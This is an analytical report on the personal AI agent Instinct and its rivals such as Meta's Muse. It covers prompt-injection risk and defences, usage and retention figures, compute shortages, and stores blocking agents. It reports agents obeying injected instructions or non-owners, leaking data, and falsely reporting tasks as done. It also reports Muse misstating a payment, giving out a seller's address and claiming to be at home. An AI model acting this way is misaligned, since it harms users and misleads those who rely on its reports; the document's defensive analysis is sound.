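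An injected instruction is most dangerous when an agent has private data, reads text from outsiders, such as strangers' emails, and can take actions. An agent without private data has little to leak, and an attacker has no way to reach one that never reads outside text. If an agent has private data and reads outside text but can't send messages, open web pages or buy anything, an injected instruction may produce a misleading summary, but it can't easily get the data out or spend money.

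Instinct needs all three for its ordinary work. To deal with a changed flight, for example, it has to read the airline's email, look up the user's plans and book something else. Inbox access adds to the risk because login codes and password-reset links arrive there. An attacker who could direct the agent might therefore get into accounts that the user had never connected to Instinct.

A message that tricks one user's Instinct will probably trick many others, since they all run on similar models. Human assistants fall for forged emails too, but the same email won't fool all of them. If a message reached all 100,000 or so Instinct users and worked on only one in a thousand, it would still compromise about 100 people.

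Cohen's test was milder than this, because Cohen owned both email accounts and asked only for a summary. If Instinct sent the summary to the new address, a stranger could have obtained the same information. If it sent the summary to Cohen's own text thread, it disclosed nothing. Either way, the test showed that someone other than the user could start a task.

Yang later repeated the test, and the attack no longer worked. Creator Economy concludes that the company seems to have resolved the issue. The company may well have fixed the version that Cohen made public, but one failed attempt can't show much more than that. An attack that succeeds 60% of the time would still fail a single test 40% of the time, and a real attacker can reword the message and send it again.

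### How well the defences hold

Shinn says Instinct has one safeguard against malicious incoming text and another that checks the agent's actions. This is sensible because an attacker has to get past both, but Shinn's description doesn't include how often either one fails. Meta has been more forthcoming about its own agent. In September it published *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026), a long engineering article meant to help readers judge how far to trust the product.

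The check on incoming text is probably harder to get right, because legitimate emails often contain instructions, such as "please reply by Friday" or "click here to confirm your booking", and an assistant that ignored them all would be useless. The check has to pick out the instructions the user would want the agent to follow. If it is itself a language model, as is often the case, an attacker can try to fool it too.

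A check on actions can be simpler, because it doesn't have to understand the attacker's text. *Keep untrusted content from authorizing agent actions* (alokrm, 2026) gives the example of an assistant summarising a customer-support ticket. Before the assistant reads the ticket, ordinary program code records who asked, which ticket they chose and where the summary may go. If the ticket contains an order to email the summary to somebody else, the model may well try to obey, but the code blocks the email because email was never part of the task. Where a person has to approve an action, the approval applies only to that exact action, so approving an email to one address doesn't allow an email to another.

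Churchill describes a demonstration of this idea at a conference held by the security company CrowdStrike on 1 September. A hidden instruction told a coding agent to steal the credentials for a cloud-computing account. The agent followed the instruction and tried to send the credentials out, but a separate program monitoring the agent rated the attempt a critical risk and blocked it. The program then stopped twelve similar attempts by other agents.

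The demonstration shows that a check can work even after the model has been fooled. It is weak evidence of how often the check works, because CrowdStrike sells the product and chose what to show on stage. The case was also relatively easy, since a coding agent almost never needs to send credentials to a stranger, whereas Instinct needs to send emails all day. A program that blocked every unusual email would stop some attacks, but also a lot of the work people want the agent to do.

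The approach is harder to apply to Instinct for another reason. "Summarise this ticket" is a narrow task, so code can easily list the actions it allows. "Keep an eye on my inbox and deal with whatever comes up" allows almost anything, depending on what emails arrive. The more freedom people give a personal agent to start work on its own, the less their instructions specify what a permission check should allow. Spear Street could require confirmation for every email to a new address and every purchase above a small amount, though this would make Instinct feel less magical. That rule would have stopped Stanton's email if the recipient was new.

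Research on other agents gives little reason for confidence. *Agents of Chaos* documents eleven cases in which agents that could use tools and communicate failed in realistic settings. Some obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed sensitive information or took destructive actions. The paper also reports attacks that failed, and case studies can't establish how common the failures are. fatherlinux (2026), in *Defending Your Agents Against Adversarial Trajectory Guidance (And Other Gnarly Things)*, cites security researchers who reported success rates of 60% to 80% when attacking a current coding agent. Those attacks exploited the way a coding agent works, so the rates don't apply to Instinct, but they show that a strong recent model isn't a sufficient defence.

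*Agents of Chaos* also found that agents sometimes reported a task as complete when it wasn't. If a user texts Instinct to delete their data, a reply of "done" therefore doesn't prove that the data is gone. It would be safer to use the deletion tool in the settings and then request a new export to see what is left.

### What the card-sharing figures show

Spear Street didn't answer TechCrunch before the article appeared. It later told the Wall Street Journal that it was taking the security concerns seriously. Shinn replied more fully in the podcast interview of 28 September, mostly by citing numbers about trust.

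Shinn told the podcast that trust takes a few weeks to build, and pointed to the 40% of users who have shared a credit card after three weeks. 龙 reports that this percentage includes people who had already stopped using the product. Including them lowers the figure, which makes it more impressive. If a quarter of users had left without sharing a card, for example, the share among the rest would be about 53%.

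The figure shows that many people are willing to take the risk, but it doesn't measure how large the risk is. Some users may have read the terms and thought about prompt injection before handing over a card, while others may have wanted a dinner reservation and not considered the risk. In a post that Captain Compliance quotes, the investor Michael Mignano predicts that people will increasingly give passwords to outside apps, "unaware of how or what they are storing for them".

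Shinn also said that 80% of users stay once they have shared at least one piece of sensitive information and really trust the agent. This figure may reflect who chooses to share, rather than any effect of sharing. Suppose 1,000 people join, of whom 400 have plenty of errands and love the product, while 600 are merely curious, and that 80% of the enthusiasts and 20% of the curious stay. If only the enthusiasts share their card details, 80% of those who share will stay, compared with 44% of all users, even though sharing had no effect on anyone.

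Timing also skews the comparison, because someone who shares a card in the third week has already stayed for two weeks. A fair comparison would start on the same day for both groups and match people who had used Instinct about equally until then. A better test would be for the company to encourage a random half of its new users to add a card early and see whether they stayed longer than the other half. The company would also have to state the period that the 80% covers, since keeping 80% of users for a month is far easier than for a year.

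The condition that users "really trust" the agent is also a problem, because the figure is close to circular if Spear Street judges trust partly by how much people use Instinct.

Sharing could still give people more reason to keep Instinct, because an agent with a card can finish more errands. They may also stay because moving their passwords, preferences and accounts to a rival is a nuisance, so staying doesn't necessarily mean they trust the company. Bhatia kept using Instinct for a month while feeling both excited and "slightly uncomfortable".

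In October, several other users told Business Insider that they had withdrawn Instinct's access. Retention figures can fail to reflect this, because someone who disconnects their email but still texts the agent for restaurant ideas may count as a retained user. The share of connected accounts that people later disconnect would better measure whether trust lasts.

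## The shortage of computing power in September 2026

By 11 September The Information had reported that Spear Street was looking for more computing power, under a headline saying the shortage could lead to new funding. Nexithon Technologies' *Instinct's $10 Billion Bet* (2026) reports that Instinct passed 100,000 users within weeks of its launch and ran short of computing power before the September round closed, though 100,000 users is very few for a consumer product.

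The likely causes of the shortage are that the number of users was growing faster than suppliers could deliver computing power, and that a proactive agent needs far more of it per user than a chatbot does. A lack of money doesn't explain it. Spear Street had already raised $350 million, or about $3,500 per user, which would have lasted nearly three years even if each user had cost $100 a month to serve.

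Nearly all the public figures on Instinct's growth and computing come only from the company, mostly from Shinn's podcast interview. The Information's reporting supports the existence of a shortage, but not Shinn's numbers.

### Five invitations each

The invitation system could slow Instinct's growth but not cap it. If the first 200 or so testers and everyone invited after them had used all five of their invitations, the first four rounds would have added 1,000, 5,000, 25,000 and 125,000 people, taking Instinct past 100,000 users.

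Growth was slow at first, according to 龙, with about five people joining on the second day. 龙 says daily growth then climbed from 1% or 2% to 10% or 11%, with no spending on marketing. Shinn says about 10% of users give away an invitation each day. That fits 10% daily growth if nearly everyone invited joins, although people from the waiting list could make up for some unused invitations.

A user who gives away one invitation every ten days runs out after 50 days. This hardly matters while growth is fast, because most users are new. If the number of users grows 10% a day, about 99% of them joined within the last 50 days. Once growth slows, a larger share of users has no invitations left, which slows growth further unless the company hands out more.

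Instinct is free, and each new user received five invitations to share. Some invitations were listed on eBay for about $300 each. 虎嗅网 reports that someone paid that price, but according to 龙, Shinn had only seen the invitations for sale.

A waiting list doesn't prove that a company is short of anything. SiliconANGLE compares Instinct with Superhuman, an email app that used invitations as marketing and at one point had 180,000 people waiting. Instinct surely benefited from the same effect, but there were early signs of a real shortage too. In August Heath passed on a rumour that the company was raising money to buy computing power and open its waiting list. Dominguez (2026), who had used Instinct for two weeks, wrote on 5 September that it was invite-only "while they scale compute". (Both reports may go back to the company.)

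### What 10% a day would have meant

At 10% growth a day, 100,000 users would become 100 million in about 72 days (ln 1,000 / ln 1.1). Instinct would have reached 100 million users in late November if it had grown at that rate from mid-September. At 11% a day, it would have taken 66 days.

Shinn told the podcast that Instinct would reach 100 million in three to four months at a growth rate of 10% a day. Growth at that rate would take less time, and three to four months implies an average of about 6% to 8% a day. Shinn may have allowed for some slowing, or may have been speaking loosely.

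Nothing suggests that Instinct came near 100 million users. The latest public count seems to be a little over 100,000, which 投中网 reported on 12 October. If Instinct had grown 10% a day from 100,000 users in mid-September, it would have had 1.3 million by then. The count may well come from the podcast interview published on 28 September, but even by that date the same growth would have produced about 345,000 users. Either Instinct passed 100,000 only shortly before the interview, or its growth had already slowed.

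In mid-October, 虎嗅网 linked the 10% to a phase of rapid growth and said registration was still closed because computing power couldn't keep up. Gazetteer SF's *the internet is starting to look like ‘complete anarchy’* (2026) still called Instinct invite-only on 2 December, but the story was about one user's experience in early October.

The most likely explanation is that Spear Street admitted fewer people than wanted to join. Interest may also have cooled, since the people most eager for such an agent presumably joined first. The company hasn't published the length of its waiting list, which would help settle this.

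### Why background work uses so much computing

If a user gets up at seven, Instinct may start at six and go through everything that has arrived, so that the day's summary is ready. During the day it also checks mail, tracks orders and continues unfinished errands. Shinn points out that coding products have no comparable background work.

In Z Finance's version of the interview, Shinn estimates that proactive agents will need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as passive AI such as chatbots. Shinn also expects more than 90% of tokens to be used for work the user never sees. Tokens are the pieces of text, usually a word or part of one, that a language model reads and writes.

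The 90% figure alone doesn't explain a factor of 100. If background work uses 90% of all tokens, it multiplies the total by ten, and it would have to use 99% to multiply the total by 100. So Shinn must also be assuming that the errands people ask for use far more tokens than a conversation with a chatbot, or that the background share will end up well above 90%.

As a rough example, suppose somebody asks a chatbot ten questions a day, and each question and its answer take 1,000 tokens, or 10,000 in total. An agent that checks 100 emails a day might read 1,000 tokens of email and 5,000 tokens of instructions and notes about the user each time. That comes to 600,000 tokens, or 60 times as many, before the user has asked for anything.

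The user might also give the agent one errand that involves 20 web pages of 5,000 tokens each. Since the model retains nothing between steps, a simple agent rereads all the earlier pages each time it opens a new one. The errand then takes 5,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) tokens, or 1.05 million. This brings the day's total to 1.65 million tokens, 165 times the chatbot's.

The difference in computing power would be smaller than that. Reading a token takes less computing power than writing one, and a system can save and reuse some of its work on text it has just read. A well-designed agent also drops pages it no longer needs and uses a small model to sort emails. Still, the example makes the lower end of Shinn's range look plausible for a busy user. The upper end would require many more errands or much closer monitoring.

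Nobody outside the company seems to have published how many tokens a personal agent uses on a typical errand, or what the errand costs. Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026) reported more generally in April that heavy users' agents were helping to cause a shortage across the industry.

Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* describes heavy users of Anthropic's Claude who reached five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes in late March. This is only a loose guide to Instinct, because how quickly users reach the limits depends on Anthropic's rules, which the company tightened for peak hours, as well as on how much computing a task needs.

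Instinct's early users may also be unusually demanding. Sheel Mohnot's 677 messages in five days, for example, average about 135 a day. If later users ask for less, the average cost per user could fall as the service grows.

Shinn says that computing needs were doubling almost every week. The number of users was growing 10% a day, which doubles it every 7.3 days, so the amount of computing per user was roughly constant and the weekly doubling came from new users. Background work explains why each user needed so much computing. 投中网 argues that computing needs may grow faster than the number of users. That could happen if people hand over more work as they come to trust the agent, but Shinn's figures don't show it.

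### Getting more work from the same chips

Shinn names several ways to cut the cost, including the mix of strong and cheap models. According to 龙, Shinn says this mix performs close to the level of leading models such as Claude Opus 5.

Instinct can also separate background work from live conversation. Users notice if a reply to their text takes a few extra seconds, but work such as sorting yesterday's receipts can wait a few hours overnight without anyone noticing. Instinct can collect such jobs and run them in batches.

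Batching saves money because a graphics processor has to fetch the model's internal numbers from memory to produce each token, and it can use them for many requests at once. A full batch takes little more time than a single request. The system can't wait long to fill a batch with live messages, and it needs spare processors for busy hours. Background jobs can use those processors when they would otherwise be idle. Batching saves less when the model reads long documents, which keep a processor busy even without batching, and Instinct does a lot of reading.

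Shinn says that this makes processing some tasks three, five or even eight times as efficient. If these tasks make up 90% of the workload, tripling their efficiency would cut the total computing needed to 0.1 + 0.9/3 = 40% of what it was. At eight times the efficiency, it would fall to about 21%. The same chips could then serve between 2.5 and 4.7 times as many users. At 10% growth a day, new users would fill the extra capacity in 10 to 16 days.

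Some background work can't wait either, including some of the most valuable proactive work. An agent that checked the inbox in an hourly batch might find Shinn's 3 p.m. contract too late. The company has to decide how much delay is acceptable for each kind of task.

Spear Street built its own inference system to run Instinct. According to Z Finance, Shinn's reason was that an agent working around the clock would cost too much to give away if it relied entirely on leading models through their makers' paid APIs. The system lets the company choose which model handles a job, when the job runs and on which machines. But a company that pays a model provider per token can rely on the provider to have enough machines. The more of its own inference Spear Street runs, the more computing capacity it has to forecast and buy for itself.

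### Ordering months ahead

About 40% of Shinn's working time goes to computing power, and the main difficulty is timing. 华尔街见闻's *日环比增长10%！“当红个人AI代理”Instinct最大的难题*, a summary of a video clip of Shinn, says that buying twice the current capacity would last a week, five times would last less than three weeks, and even ten times wouldn't last long. At 10% growth a day, the three purchases would last about 7, 17 and 24 days. Delivery takes months, so machines ordered when the shortage appears arrive far too late to prevent it.

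The company therefore has to order enough computing power for the number of users it expects to have several months later, and small differences in the growth rate change that number greatly. The table starts from 100,000 users and uses a delivery time of 90 days.

| Daily growth | Users when the machines arrive |
|---|---|
| 1% | 245,000 |
| 2% | 594,000 |
| 5% | 8.1 million |
| 10% | 531 million |

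Nobody would order enough machines for 531 million people based on a few weeks of fast growth. Growth was bound to slow, but Spear Street had to guess when. If it ordered for 5% growth and got 2%, about 93% of the machines would sit idle, while the reverse would leave it with room for about one in 14 of the people who wanted to join.

Shinn also said that mistakes are expensive, by a factor of three or four. 龙 and 华尔街见闻 take this to mean the cost of wrong forecasts in general. 投中网 takes it to mean the extra cost of buying capacity at short notice, which is easier to make sense of.

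On that reading, it makes financial sense for a company to order somewhat more machines than it will probably need. Suppose a machine costs $1 if the company orders it months ahead, or $3 if the company waits and then turns out to need it. Ordering early is cheaper on average whenever the chance of needing the machine is above one in three. If the later price is $4, the chance only has to be above one in four.

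This assumes that computing capacity is available at short notice, which was doubtful in 2026. At a spring panel held by The Information, speakers described a bidding war for graphics processors, with the fiercest competition since 2022. Large AI companies could treat such spending as routine, but it could easily use up everything a startup earned.

Spear Street could also leave people on the waiting list, which was cheaper than buying computing power at short notice. Idle machines cost money every day, and overloading the service would have made it worse for existing users. A waiting list costs almost nothing by comparison, as long as the people on it don't lose interest or sign up for a rival.

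## Meta's Muse and the other large companies' agents

On 8 September 2026, three weeks before Instinct announced its $1 billion round, Meta launched a personal agent called Muse. Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, so it could offer a similar product to billions of people without requiring an invitation. OpenAI, Apple and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, formerly xAI) also have agents that compete with Instinct.

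### What Muse does

Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that can send emails, book travel, fill in forms, and haggle over a bill or the price of a used car. It can also turn a recipe video saved on Instagram into a grocery list. People write to Muse in its own app, on its website or in WhatsApp. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* that Muse was available at launch only to adults in the United States.

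Like Instinct, Muse works on its own computer in the cloud. But the user can watch its browser, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), and read a record of what it has done and plans to do. This addresses much of the complaint that Instinct's text thread hides what the agent is doing.

Passwords go into secure storage on the agent's computer, and Meta says Muse can use them without seeing them. Presumably ordinary software fills in the login form, so the password never appears in the text the model reads. If so, a malicious email couldn't get the model to reveal the password, although it might still get the model to log in and do something harmful.

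Muse can pay with Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe. Link creates a card number that works only once, so a thief who steals it from a shop can't use it. Link also covers lost or damaged goods and some returns. These protections don't stop Muse from buying the wrong thing.

A separate program called Sentinel decides whether to allow each action, forbid it or require the user's approval. Users can let Muse read their mail without letting it send any, or limit a permission to one task or period. Meta's executives told Axios that asking about every small action would teach people to approve requests without reading them. They are probably right, but this makes it important which actions Meta considers small.

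Muse is free for ordinary use, so Meta is giving away computing, which Spear Street couldn't buy fast enough. Heavier users can pay $20 or $100 a month. Gear Live (2026) puts the free allowance at 100 million tokens a week. A Gizmodo reviewer used 11% of it to make a 3D adventure game, an imitation Mac operating system and 50 versions of a theme song. The busy user in the earlier computing example, at 1.65 million tokens a day, would use about 12% if Meta counts tokens the same way.

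### Ten million downloads

Hall (2026) reported in *Meta's new Muse AI agent app overtakes ChatGPT as top iPhone app* that Muse was the top free iPhone app in the United States by 18 September. Revell (2026) reported in *Meta's Muse becomes App Store's hottest download* that Muse was still ahead of ChatGPT four days later.

EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026) reports that Muse had an estimated 10.2 million US downloads in its first 40 days, according to the research firm Sensor Tower. Only 11 other apps had passed 10 million US downloads that quickly. 男子ハック's *MetaのAIアプリ「Muse」、米国1000万ダウンロードを40日で突破* (2026) adds that ChatGPT's app had 3.7 million in its first 40 days. That comparison somewhat favors Muse, because ChatGPT's app came out half a year after its website and was at first available only for iPhones.

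Meta also paid for a lot of this attention. Muse accounted for 39% of Meta's US advertising spending in the first part of October, up from 23% in September. Heavy advertising tends to attract people who try an app once and leave, but 30% of Muse's US users were still using it after seven days and 23% after 14. The averages for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were 19% after seven days and 16% after 14.

If 23% of those 10.2 million downloads led to at least two weeks of use, Muse would have about 2.3 million such users, more than 20 times Instinct's entire user base. Some of them may not be using it for errands.

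### A double booking and an unexpected visitor

Brown tested Muse by having it book two nights at a Marriott hotel in Santa Monica, California, and described the result in *Meta’s Muse Agent Almost Cost Me $414*, which The Information published on 12 September. The details here come from an AI-written French summary, Le Fil IA's *L'agent Muse de Meta a failli me coûter 414 dollars* (2026). Muse reported that the payment had failed and the card had not been charged, but the charge had gone through. After receiving a screenshot of the charge, Muse produced a confirmation number. It had made two bookings for the same stay, and hotel staff had to cancel one to spare Brown a further $408 plus taxes and fees.

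Muse may have tried again because its own error message reported that the first attempt had failed. A payment page can show an error after the seller has taken the money, so an error doesn't always mean the payment failed. Payment software prevents double charges by giving each purchase a unique label, and the payment company ignores a second request with the same label. An agent that clicks through a hotel's website usually can't add a label, so it should look for a confirmation email before it tries again. Asking the user for approval is a weak defence in this case, because Brown did want the room and had just read that the first attempt had failed.

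Other testers had smaller disappointments. TechRadar's *Meta's chief AI officer says its Muse AI can save you $1,000* reports savings of just $35. 葉 (2026), in *Meta AI助理Muse購物傳超收費用 潛在風險引金融界警惕*, reports that a CNET columnist had Muse buy a belt and found a $5 discrepancy in the final price that Muse couldn't explain.

The worst published case involved Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, who had let Muse handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian, says that Muse agreed a price with a buyer and sent him Robb's address. When the buyer arrived with his family and texted, Muse replied "yep I'm here!" Robb knew nothing about it, and the family left after 20 minutes.

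Robb had entered the address as the pickup location but said this wasn't permission to give it to buyers. Meta was investigating. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, notes that Muse may have acted within permissions it already had. If so, that is arguably more worrying, because the safeguards would have worked as designed and still let Muse invite a stranger over. Muse also falsely claimed to be at home, which no permission setting excuses.

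### Grok Bot, Dots and Siri

SpaceXAI's Grok Bot was available by about the end of August, when Creator Economy compared it with Instinct. The user gives each bot in a team its own job, and the bots share one cloud computer. Peter Yang's team included "Cheap Dad", which watches for travel discounts, buys things with approval and lists items on Facebook Marketplace from a photo. Yang called Grok Bot the best agent for work that has to run in the cloud, but wouldn't trust it with financial data. Deleting a bot leaves its files and logged-in browser sessions on the shared computer, and Yang couldn't find a way to wipe the machine permanently.

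OpenAI unveiled Dots on 29 September, the day after Instinct's announcement. Each dot is an agent with its own cloud computer and a fuzzy cartoon character. People can reach it through ChatGPT, text messages, Slack or Microsoft Teams. It can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026). CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* mostly describes office work, such as scheduling meetings, but also mentions travel arrangements.

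The journalist Casey Newton briefly tried OpenAI's Dots and found it the most impressive of the new agents, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). Newton's dot turned down a radio invitation that clashed with another appointment. It also helped complete an insurance form by finding the office lease, searching city websites and checking the budget.

OpenAI first offered Dots to people on its expensive plans, which were Pro, Business Premium and Enterprise (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). On 2 December it added ChatGPT Plus, its standard paid plan for individuals, and extended Dots to the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. The examples in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* are now much closer to Instinct's. In one, a dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago has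 dropped in price by $300, checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request. There is still no free version, though OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said to expect a mass-market version "someday".

Siri, Apple's assistant, has come with the iPhone since 2011. Dotson counts an agentic version of it among Instinct's rivals. Siri takes spoken or typed requests and can act inside other apps if their developers have given it specific actions to use. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Google's Gemini models would support a more personal version of Siri. It is less clear how much of an errand Siri can do when no app supports it, such as arguing with a gym about a cancellation.

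### How they compare with Instinct

| Agent | Access to users | Models and computing power | Control of the phone or messaging app | Advertising business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instinct | Invitations; a little over 100,000 users in October | Mostly other companies' models; short of computing power | None | None |
| Muse | Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp | Its own models and data centres | WhatsApp and Messenger | Nearly all of Meta's revenue |
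| Grok Bot | X and Grok | Its own models and data centres | X's messages only | Ads on X |
| Dots | ChatGPT's paying users | Its own models, with very large computing contracts | None | Ads for some ChatGPT users since early 2026 |
| Siri | Already on every iPhone | Partly Google's models | The iPhone's operating system and iMessage | Small beside device sales |

Instinct comes last on three of the four points. It does best on advertising, but its advantage there is smaller than it looks. Muse carries no ads, and Meta says it doesn't share Muse conversations with its advertising systems. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has said that Meta plans to fund Muse by taking a cut of transactions, which is Shinn's plan too. Commissions give a company a reason to have its agent favor one hotel over another, whether or not the company also sells ads.

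The best argument for the large companies is that they can copy what Instinct does well more easily than Instinct can acquire their resources. Shinn tried Muse, called it a good product and accepted that others could build an assistant about as capable as Instinct, according to 投中网. Meta can give such an assistant away, advertise it on its own apps and wait years for a profit. It could also match Instinct's $1 billion round without much trouble. Spear Street has to compete with the large companies to buy computing power.

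Coordination between friends' agents would also tend to favor the biggest network. If Instinct's 100,000 users and Muse's estimated 2.3 million were spread randomly among the roughly 270 million adults in the United States, a person with 200 contacts would know, on average, 0.07 Instinct users and 1.7 Muse users. People invite their friends, so Instinct's real figure is surely higher, but Meta already knows who many people's friends are.

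The argument for an independent agent is that most people use several of these companies' products. Somebody may have an iPhone, a Gmail account and a family group on WhatsApp, and buy nearly everything from Amazon. The companies have reasons to keep each other out, and Amazon has already blocked Muse from its store (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). Spear Street has no phone, shop or social network to favour. It can also change models whenever a better one appears, while Meta has good reason to keep using its own even when a rival's is better.

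Neutrality doesn't guarantee access, however. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, has reportedly said the bank won't let outside agents such as Muse connect to customers' accounts, and a startup is unlikely to be treated better. An open standard would help small agents more than neutrality. Meta and Sierra, Shinn's former employer, are developing one called the Personal Agent Protocol, which sets out how to verify an agent's identity and its user's authorisation. If banks and shops adopt it, Instinct could connect to them the same way Muse does.

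Shinn puts more weight on how the agent behaves over several weeks, such as whether it interrupts at the right moment. New features go first to Shinn, then to the team and a small group of users, and finally to everyone. This kind of care is hard to see in a benchmark, and the Santa Monica booking shows that a huge company can release an agent without enough of it. The market is also still open. Shinn says, for example, that hardly anyone in a typical café has an AI continuously handling their daily affairs.

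On balance, the large companies are better placed to win the mass market. People who only need occasional errands done have little reason to be loyal to one agent, and a free one from a familiar company will be good enough for most people once it stops making errors like double-booking rooms. Instinct has a better chance with people who delegate a lot and notice when one agent works better than another. They could support a good business, but there are fewer of them than the billion free users Shinn wants.

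### iMessage, WhatsApp and Gmail

Instinct also needs its rivals' permission to operate as it does now. Apple's iMessage may still carry nearly half of its traffic.

Apple's official route for companies is Messages for Business, which requires them to register and to let customers reach a human. The customer's own messages appear in grey there, but Creator Economy describes Instinct's chats as having the blue bubbles of ordinary iMessage, so Instinct probably uses ordinary iMessage accounts. Apple doesn't offer a public interface for automating large numbers of these accounts, so it could restrict them without changing any promise to developers.

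Apple's changes can hurt companies much larger than Spear Street. Its limits on tracking iPhone users cost Meta about $10 billion of revenue in 2022, by Meta's own estimate, according to the investment blog UncoverAlpha. UncoverAlpha argues that Muse largely escapes such control because it runs in Meta's data centre, not on the phone. Instinct's computer isn't on the phone either, but its conversation with the user still passes through Apple, whereas Meta can fall back on WhatsApp.

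WhatsApp has the most explicit rule. Since January 2026, Meta's terms for businesses have barred companies from using WhatsApp's business interface to offer a general-purpose AI assistant. An airline may still use AI to answer questions about its flights, because the AI isn't its main product. Competition authorities in Italy and Brazil have challenged the rule. Meta's own agent, Muse, is available inside WhatsApp. Instinct works there too, though it isn't clear how its service fits the terms. Meta would have a commercial reason to enforce them.

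Losing either messaging service would hurt Instinct, but the company could survive by moving conversations to SMS. US mobile carriers require businesses to register to use SMS, but they don't sell a notable competing agent. Users would lose some conveniences, and people abroad who rarely use SMS might leave.

Gmail would be much harder to replace, because it supplies the information that makes Instinct useful. Google requires apps that read Gmail to pass a review, and those that keep the data on their own servers also need regular outside security assessments. The apps may use the mail only for features their users can see. These rules are reasonable and also apply to ordinary email apps, so Google would find it awkward to single out Instinct while promoting its own assistant, Gemini. Google would have a much better reason to restrict Instinct's access after a serious leak of customers' mail.

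If Google withdrew access, Instinct would have to rely on messages users forwarded to it. It could still learn of a flight change that way, but it couldn't reply from the user's account or add the new departure time to their Google Calendar.

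## Online stores that block shopping agents and stores that admit them

Apple and Google could shut Instinct out but apparently haven't. Some online stores, however, have started blocking shopping agents, which are personal agents used to search, compare or buy on their sites. Amazon blocked Muse on 20 September 2026, 12 days after Meta launched it. By December, eBay, several airlines and some large banks were also restricting agents, while Walmart and Shopify had opened their checkouts to them.

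### From Amazon's block to Walmart's programme

Amazon asked Meta to exclude its store from Muse, and Meta refused. According to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), Amazon complained that Muse broke its conditions of use by entering the store without disclosing that it was an agent or which company ran it. Amazon also said that Muse captured customers' login details and called its behaviour a security and privacy risk.

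Both this and Meta's statement that Muse can use passwords without seeing them may be true, although they seem to conflict. The model may never see the passwords that Meta's cloud computer stores, and Amazon may object to their being stored.

An Amazon spokesperson said that apps that buy for customers should "respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate". International Business Times' *How America's Biggest Retailers Are Handling AI Agents* (2026) reports that the spokesperson also said food delivery apps work this way with restaurants. The comparison is not quite accurate, because delivery apps listed many restaurants without asking until California and other states banned the practice.

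Anyone who sent Muse to Amazon now got an automatic message objecting to the agent's continued, unauthorised access (Kitson, 2026, *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent*). Meta's main response was to sign up other stores. By 22 September it had a deal with Shopify, whose software runs a large number of independent online stores. Muse would be able to pay at these stores through Shop Pay, Shopify's checkout service (Albu, 2026, *Meta partners with Shopify to bring Shop Pay checkout to Muse AI*). On 1 October, Kitson still described purchases through Muse as coming soon (2026, *Meta’s Muse will soon be able to complete purchases for users*).

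Many merchants may not have noticed that they were taking part. *Shopify Now Enrolls Your Store In Every New AI Shopping Channel* (Manic, 2026) found that a default setting shared eligible stores' products with Meta on launch day. Shopify had changed its approach. An earlier MediaPost article, *Amazon, Shopify Seen Using Code To Block AI Agents*, described both companies adding code to keep out other companies' agents.

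In October Amazon stopped Grok Bot from placing orders, and Elon Musk mused about starting a competitor. Meta reached agreements with Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy. On 21 October Walmart went further and said it would let outside agents shop on its site. Each agent gets its own profile in the customer's account, and the customer sets its spending limit. Sunil (2026) also mentions purchase approvals and privacy safeguards in *Walmart lets AI agents shop for customers as Amazon cracks down*. A separate profile should let Walmart distinguish the agent's orders from the customer's own.

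eBay's position is harder to pin down. Its user agreement already banned agents that place orders without human review, but Muse could still browse. Apetrei (2026), in *eBay restricts third-party AI agents, including Meta’s Muse*, describes a reader of The Verge who had Muse compile a daily digest of watches for sale, until one day it could no longer retrieve any listings. eBay said that it had no blanket ban and that it blocks unauthorised scraping, the automated copying of a site's data, when it detects it. It didn't explain why Muse had lost access. In some of The Verge's own tests, Muse sent users to outside sites that mirrored eBay's listings, which can hardly be what eBay wanted.

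### What this means for Instinct

There is little evidence that stores block Instinct specifically. Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026) quotes an October article from The Verge that mentions reports that Instinct couldn't use Amazon, but its only link about Instinct is to one user's post on X. The post is believable because Amazon generally blocks outside agents, but it doesn't establish whether Amazon recognised Instinct by name or only detected that software was operating the browser.

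No published example shows what an Instinct user sees when a store blocks the agent. A Muse user can read Amazon's message in the agent's browser, but an Instinct user depends on the agent to report the block, and the agent could easily mistake it for a broken website.

Airlines probably matter more to Instinct than Amazon does, because travel makes up about half of what people spend through it. Delta prevents agents from booking tickets, and United also restricts them. In Shinn's example of a user who has to be in New York tonight, Instinct could still compare fares, but if the best flight were on Delta, the user would have to book it themselves.

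Banks that block agents could interfere with Shinn's other example, in which the agent searches bank transactions for unused subscriptions. JPMorgan Chase keeps agents out of customers' accounts, and Charles Schwab has confirmed that it does too. American Express has told customers that an agent signing in with their credentials "may no longer be able to connect", according to Slashdot's *Will AI Bots Ever Catch on for Online Shopping?* (2026), which mostly quotes a CNBC report of 27 November.

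The table covers the main sites whose treatment of agents was public by early December.

| Site | Treatment of outside agents | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Blocks Muse and Grok Bot; users report that Instinct and Dots don't work either | Slashdot, Slashdot |
| eBay | Bans orders without human review; allows some searching | Apetrei |
| Kohl's | Blocks or limits agents | Slashdot |
| Target | Lets agents browse in some cases and blocks them in others | Apetrei |
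| Coach | Allows browsing but not checkout | Slashdot |
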